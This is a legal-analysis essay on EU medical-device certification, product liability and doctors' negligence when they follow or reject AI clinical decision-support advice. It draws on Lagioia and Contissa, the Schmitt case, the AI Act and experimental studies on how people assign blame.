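Lagioia and Contissa contrast class I, where the producer assesses its own device, with class III, where a notified body and an expert panel take part. In their main text, they say little about the classes in between, which include most medical software. Article 52 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body for these classes too.

| Class | Who assesses software before sale | What they examine |
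|---|---|---|
| I | Usually the producer alone | The producer's own technical documentation |
| IIa | Notified body | The producer's quality management system, and documentation for at least one representative device in each category |
| IIb | Notified body | The same, with at least one representative device in each generic group |
| III | Notified body | The quality management system and the documentation for the device itself |

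The article's account of the expert panel is a bigger problem. Its main text contradicts footnote 35, which largely limits the panel's role to implants and is closer to the law. Article 54 requires that a panel be consulted for class III implants and for class IIb active devices that deliver or remove medicines, and Watson is neither. The producer of any class III device can choose to ask a panel to comment on its plans for clinical studies.

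So if a doctor's protection requires both a notified body and an expert panel, as the main text says, a doctor who relied on a system like Watson could not be protected even if the system were in class III. The argument can still hold without the panel, because the 2011 ruling, as Lagioia and Contissa report it, rests on trust in the notified body.

Class III would still make a difference, because the notified body would have to look at the particular system and not just at a sample of the producer's devices. Article 61 also normally requires a clinical investigation (a study of the device in people), with exceptions for cases such as modified versions of a device already on sale. For a doctor deciding whether to trust a system, such a study is more useful than the label "class III".

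But Mitchell and Ploem (2018) point out in *Legal challenges for the implementation of advanced clinical digital decision support systems* that an assessment before sale can't prevent every error or misuse and does not account for later changes in the algorithm. The Regulation partly deals with this through yearly audits and checks on planned design changes. A notified body also assesses the device for its stated purpose, so a certificate for lung cancer should not protect a doctor who uses the system on a patient with leukaemia.

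### Whether patients can sue a notified body

If certification protects the doctor, an injured patient may want to sue the organisation that granted it. The leading EU case, *Schmitt* (C-219/15), arose from the scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that made breast implants with industrial silicone. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

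In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the device directive then in force did not by itself give patients a right to damages from a notified body, and left that question to national law. The court also held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Schmitt lost in the German courts, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women. A patient's chances of getting damages from a notified body therefore depend on the country and the facts of the case.

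Lagioia and Contissa note that the new Regulation turned the inspections at issue in *Schmitt* into explicit duties. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. For class III devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of raw materials matches the number of finished products. These duties make it easier to show that a notified body was careless. But the check on materials is useless for software, and someone inspecting a CDSS would need to test it on new patient data.

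The scandal is also a problem for the class III proposal, because breast implants were in class III and the strictest procedure did not stop a company that deceived its inspectors. A doctor who used those implants could reasonably say that the defect was hidden, but that defence would not have made the patients any safer.

### The proposed revision of Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, which would rewrite Rule 11. According to the consultancy deGRANDSON's *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, software would start in class I and move up depending on the severity of the situation and the significance of the information. Class III would cover critical situations in which a wrong output could cause death or irreversible harm. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists,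 reported that a Commission official said the aim was to match the class to clinical risk and avoid moving software into higher classes.

Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) expects that some software would no longer need a notified body, and warns that "serious" and "critical" leave too much room for interpretation. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or above. The industry association COCIR's *EU MDR Targeted Revision Classification Rule 11* objects that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are also too vague. The wording matters for Watson because its producer would have a reason to say that it only informs the doctor.

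The proposal could produce the result Lagioia and Contissa want for an oncology system, but the reason would be that cancer is a critical condition, not that the system is highly automated. For less serious conditions, it would weaken their scheme, because a CDSS that fell to class I would have a CE mark based on the producer's own declaration. On their theory, the doctor could not rely on that mark.

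Certificates now last at most five years. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the proposal could make them valid indefinitely, with periodic reviews that depend on the device's risk. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would also let notified bodies cover their liability through a recognised guarantee fund, which might make it easier for successful claimants to get paid. The proposal is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text.

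### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, covering training data, accuracy, transparency and human oversight, among other things. AI medical software is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. This supports the idea that AI needs more scrutiny than other software, but the extra scrutiny starts at class IIa, which makes a class III classification less necessary. A CDSS moved down to class I would normally be subject to neither notified-body assessment nor the high-risk rules.

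Those rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. Even then, a type of system already on sale can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. So for some years, a CE mark on a CDSS will not show that anyone has checked it against the AI Act.

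The industry had wanted more than a delay. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complained that industrial AI was exempted but medical devices were not. But the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where producers can skip AI Act duties because product laws already give equal protection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the proposed revision of the device rules would go further by making them the main framework for medical AI.

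### The new rules on liability

None of these safety laws determines when a doctor is negligent. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. As Portolano Cavallo explains, it would have required defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's negligence had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the doctor's protection still depends on national law. Courts outside Italy don't have to follow the Court of Cassation, so a certificate that protects a doctor in Italy might not protect one in Germany.

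The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The 1985 directive was written for movable goods, which left room to argue that software was not a product. The new directive expressly includes software and AI, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The patient still bears the burden of proof, but the new directive lightens it. A court must presume a defect if the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The producer can rebut these presumptions.

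This supports Lagioia and Contissa's argument, because protecting the doctor is fairer if the patient has a realistic claim against the producer. Mitchell and Ploem had already argued that the doctor's involvement would probably not reduce the producer's liability, because producers can foresee that doctors will rely on their systems.

The certificate that helps the doctor can also help the producer, who will cite it as evidence that the system was as safe as people could expect. Al Mureden (2025), in *Dispositivi medici AI-driven e responsabilità del produttore*, examines the problem of harm caused by compliant devices. One possible answer is Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code, which makes anyone who carries on a dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes unless they took every suitable precaution. Others would keep such claims within EU product liability law.

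Suppose Ms L's oncologist had used a certified system that went on sale in 2027. Ms L probably could not show that the system broke a safety rule, and a wrong diagnosis at the top of a ranked list is not an obvious malfunction. Her best chance would be the presumption for complex products. She could ask the court to order the producer to disclose its test results, and try to show that the system missed her type of leukaemia more often than the producer had told doctors.

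## Whether doctors must follow the AI, and the risk that they do so to protect themselves

Suppose a certified system had correctly identified Ms L's leukaemia, but her oncologist rejected the diagnosis and treated her for something else. The software had no defect, so Ms L would have to blame the oncologist. Her claim would depend partly on whether doctors have a duty to follow a system that may be more accurate than they are.

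Lagioia and Contissa treat this as a question about who has the authority to decide, and compare three models.

| Who has authority | Standard of care | Doctor who rejects correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | What one can reasonably expect of an average doctor in the field | Liable only if negligent |
| The AI system | The machine's diagnosis | Liable for breaching a duty to follow it |
| Both | The medical standard for the doctor's tasks, and the standard of machine-generated diagnosis for the system's tasks | Liable only if negligent |

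Lagioia and Contissa reject human authority because it treats Watson as a mere tool for managing information, whereas hospitals use such systems on the assumption that the systems outperform people. They also reject AI authority, and argue for what they call shared decision-making authority. In this model, doctor and machine share control and form a "joint cognitive system", a concept from the engineering researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods.

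The doctor keeps more authority under this model than its name suggests. She oversees the system, decides whether to rely on it and explains the result to the patient. Lagioia and Contissa conclude that AI cannot replace the human expert as the source of decision-making authority. As the table shows, a doctor who rejects correct advice is in the same position under human and shared authority. The two models differ more when she follows wrong advice. Under shared authority, the analysis was the machine's task, so she can cite its certificate in her defence. She would find it harder under human authority to argue that part of the decision was not hers.

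The combined standard of care is incomplete. A court would have to turn the machine's standard into a test for the producer, such as whether the system missed more cancers than comparable systems, but Lagioia and Contissa don't develop one. They also don't say how much weight a doctor should give a confidence score that conflicts with her own examination, which is where she most needs guidance.

### The case for AI authority

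One argument for giving AI authority comes from evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing care on the best available research. If strong evidence supports a diagnosis, that diagnosis is the most justified one, and a machine can take in far more evidence than a doctor. Lagioia and Contissa take this argument from Jason Millar and Ian Kerr, who wrote about "expert robots" in 2013.

The other argument is that the machine is right more often. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joëlle Pineau warned in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually make superior machine diagnosis the standard of care. Doctors could not meet that standard unaided, so they would have to follow advice that they could neither understand nor control. The paper's subtitle refers to "tort-induced over-reliance on machine learning", meaning that the fear of lawsuits would push doctors to defer to machines.

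### Patients, explanation and trust

Lagioia and Contissa reply that good care depends on more than published evidence, because patients differ in their biology, values and goals. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose different treatments if one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants to avoid months of side effects. This is a good argument against letting a machine choose the treatment, but a weaker one against letting it make the diagnosis, since whether Ms L has leukaemia doesn't depend on her values.

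They next reply that a doctor needs to know why the system reached a particular result, for instance whether the patient's age or one symptom was decisive, so that she can look for counterarguments. She may also have noticed things that the system can't perceive, such as an unusual body odour or how the tissue feels. Patients need a different kind of explanation. Telling Ms L that most people with her symptoms have a certain disease is less helpful than telling her what is causing those symptoms, and a doctor can adapt the explanation to what Ms L already understands and how she feels.

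Lagioia and Contissa call systems like Watson black boxes that give recommendations "without supporting explanations". This is in tension with their statement a few pages earlier that each of Watson's diagnoses links back to the evidence behind its confidence score. They could answer that a list of evidence does not show how the system weighed it, but the links would still let an oncologist check whether Watson had relied on an outdated trial or misread a test result. A court could then expect more of the oncologist, as Wei and colleagues argue for explainable systems.

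EU law does little to guarantee a fuller explanation. Lagioia and Contissa cite the duty in the General Data Protection Regulation to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but it's doubtful that this applies when a doctor makes the final choice. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act does not cover AI in medical devices.

Lagioia and Contissa's last reply is about trust. Patients have to rely on people who know much more than they do, and a good doctor puts them at ease and so learns about symptoms they might not otherwise mention. Lagioia and Contissa fear that patients would distrust a machine that took over this role and might ignore its advice. This is a prediction, as they give no data on how patients react to medical AI. Even if they are right, doctors could be required to follow the machine's diagnosis and still listen, examine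 and explain.

The replies show why a doctor should stay involved, but they don't settle how a court should treat a doctor who disagreed with the system and was wrong.

### Defensive reliance

A doctor who expects to be blamed for such a mistake may engage in defensive reliance, following an AI's advice because departing from it is legally risky rather than because she trusts it. Lagioia and Contissa don't use this term or measure the effect, but they say that under AI authority any departure from the system's advice could make a doctor liable for negligence. That would give her an obvious reason to comply. They don't ask whether their own model creates the same incentive.

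It can, as this example with invented figures shows. A system certified in class III ranks disease A first for Ms L. Her oncologist has examined her and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she has disease B and a 40 per cent chance that she has disease A. The two diseases need different treatments, and treating her for the wrong one would do equal harm in either case.

- **If she follows the software,** there is a 60 per cent chance that Ms L is harmed. The certificate gives the oncologist a good defence, so suppose that she would lose only 10 per cent of such cases. Her overall risk of liability is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 per cent.
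- **If she treats disease B,** the chance of harm falls to 40 per cent. But she would then have to explain why she overruled a certified system that turned out to be right. Suppose that she would lose 30 per cent of such cases. Her overall risk is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent.

The oncologist can therefore halve her legal risk by giving a treatment that she thinks is probably wrong. More generally, let *q* be the probability that the software is wrong, *f* the chance of losing in court after following wrong advice, and *d* the chance of losing after rejecting right advice. Rejecting the advice is legally safer only if *q* is greater than *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is 75 per cent in this example. For Ms L, rejecting it is better once *q* passes 50 per cent. The calculation by Wei and colleagues was for a doctor with no opinion of her own, but a doctor with a well-founded opinion has the same problem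 whenever *d* is larger than *f*.

Lagioia and Contissa's main safeguard is an exception for a doctor who had good evidence against the advice, which can include wrong results in similar cases. Such evidence raises *f*. It also lowers *d*, because it would help the doctor justify departing from the advice. If the two become equal, the threshold falls to 50 per cent and the doctor's interest matches the patient's. So the exception should work well when, for example, a laboratory result clearly contradicts the software.

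The exception works less well when the doctor's doubts come from experience or from something she noticed at the bedside, the kind of judgement Lagioia and Contissa want doctors to contribute. A court may not accept such doubts as good evidence. The exception also gives a doctor who intends to follow the software anyway a reason to keep her doubts out of the patient's notes, because she could lose the certificate's protection if she recorded them.

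In their scenario of a doctor who rejects correct advice, Lagioia and Contissa write that full certification may work as a guarantee that the system is trustworthy and as the basis for the legitimate expectation principle. But that principle protects reliance, and they don't explain how it would help a doctor who did not rely on the system. Ms L's lawyer could use the same guarantee against the doctor by asking why she distrusted a machine that experts had approved. Lagioia and Contissa could close this gap by proposing that a doctor who records reasonable grounds for rejecting the advice receive the same protection as one who follows it.

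### Experiments on blame

Whether *d* is larger than *f* is partly an empirical question. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. They analysed the answers of 1,356, having excluded the others mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to advise on chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual one of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

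Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| Group | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
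|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

In every group, the doctor who rejected standard advice received the lowest rating, but that doctor had departed from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the unusual dose, a penalty of 1.22 points. Among US adults in 2023, the penalty was only 0.42 points. Doctors may therefore have had more reason to fear disagreeing with AI in 2020 than in 2023, although changes in the sample could explain some of the difference.

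Radiologists seem to face a harsher reaction. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. They saw radiologists as more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein said that this could be worse for radiologists than missing an abnormality without any AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants judged radiologists less harshly after learning the AI's error rates.

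In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues then tested whether radiologists could reduce their malpractice risk by working differently. Their 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient. The AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result visible, 74.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

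This finding is useful to hospitals because an independent first reading gives the doctor evidence that she used her own judgement. But it takes more time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a double reading also reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, Baird describes why radiologists might follow AI to protect themselves: "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". But these experiments measure how people assign blame, not what doctors do. Unlike a doctor deciding whether to follow the AI, all of the participants also knew that the patient had been harmed and, in cases where the doctor wrongly overruled the AI, that the AI had been right.

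### Doctors' own concerns

There is little evidence on how doctors behave. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians, most of them still in specialist training, about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. The physicians thought that using their own clinical judgement was still the best way to protect both patients and themselves. They also worried that the fast pace of hospital work, rather than fear of lawsuits, would lead them or their colleagues to default to the system's answer. They were unsure how their usual ways of reducing legal risk, such as documenting decisions, would have to change.

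Interviews in England's National Health Service suggest that the fear can fade. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports interviews with staff before and after a hospital introduced software that prioritises chest X-rays. Beforehand, liability was the radiologists' main ethical and legal concern. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. Software that sorts X-rays is easier to overrule than a system that names a disease and cites research for it, so the interviews offer only modest reassurance about Watson's successors.

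So it is plausible that some doctors follow AI to protect themselves, but none of these studies shows how often they do so or how many patients it harms.

### What US jurors can show about European courts

American juries decide many malpractice cases after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges decide, usually relying on an independent, court-appointed medical expert. The ratings of US adults are therefore weak evidence of how a German or Italian court would rule. They are better evidence of the intuitions patients bring to a dispute and of the legal risk American doctors face.

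The German doctors in the 2026 experiment are a closer match, because Tacconelli and colleagues asked them to imagine being the medical expert in the case. They were more lenient than the public and gave even the lowest-rated doctor 5.31 out of 7. When the doctor gave the standard dose, disagreeing with the AI lowered the rating by only 0.24 points, which was not statistically significant. When the doctor gave the unusual dose, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.76 points, which was significant.

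This suggests that in Germany a doctor who overrules the AI to give standard care faces little risk of liability, while one who departs from both the AI's advice and standard care faces more. In the worked example, the oncologist's risk would then depend heavily on whether her colleagues would also have treated disease B. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single cancer scenario and from doctors at four university hospitals, who may have less experience of court work than actual court experts. The experiment also left out the hospital, which is often the main defendant in Italy.

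### When a court should expect an explanation

English law gives doctors some freedom to disagree with AI. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must be logically defensible. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under these rules a doctor is not automatically negligent for rejecting the advice of an AI system that performs better on average. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and its average accuracy can hide poor results for kinds of patients who are rare in the training data.

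Berz would expect a doctor to justify departing from the advice only if the system is lawfully in use and suitable for the patient, an authoritative body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A CE mark allows doctors to use a system but does not oblige them to rely on it. Following its advice blindly can also be negligent, for instance if other clinical evidence contradicts it.

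This is more precise than Lagioia and Contissa's model because it specifies when a doctor has to explain herself and makes explanation by the machine one of the conditions. But doctors would still have an incentive to follow the AI to protect themselves. Once NICE has endorsed a system, a doctor who follows it is presumed to have acted reasonably, while a doctor who departs from it has to give reasons. Berz suggests that serious disagreements, for example in cancer care, could go automatically to a second doctor, which may help more. Ms L's oncologist would no longer have to choose alone between her own judgement and her legal safety, although the hospital would have to pay for the extra opinion.

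In *La medicina difensiva al tempo dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Natale expects AI to produce new kinds of defensive medicine in Italy. Doctors might order unnecessary tests, use only certified systems, document every decision excessively, buy special insurance or refuse to use AI. Natale doesn't list following advice that one doubts. Using only certified systems is a likely side effect of Lagioia and Contissa's scheme, since a doctor whose protection depends on certification has good reason to avoid uncertified systems, even if they are cheaper or more innovative. Natale also argues that a doctor who unjustifiably refuses to use an adequate system could be negligent, so refusing AI may not be safe either.

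Italy's parliament has since legislated on who decides, passing Law 132/2025 in September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). According to FNOMCeO (2025), the national federation of Italian doctors' professional bodies, Article 7(5) allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but always leaves the decision to the medical profession. Article 7(6) requires these systems to be reliable and to be regularly checked and updated.

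This rules out AI authority in Italy, so Ms L's oncologist would not be negligent merely because she rejected the AI's advice. The ordinary test of negligence would still apply. If she had followed wrong advice, Ms L's lawyer could cite Article 7(5) to argue that the decision was the oncologist's and that the system's certificate should not excuse it. If courts accepted that argument, doctors would have less to gain legally from following the AI, but only because those who trusted a certified system would have less protection than Lagioia and Contissa want to give them.
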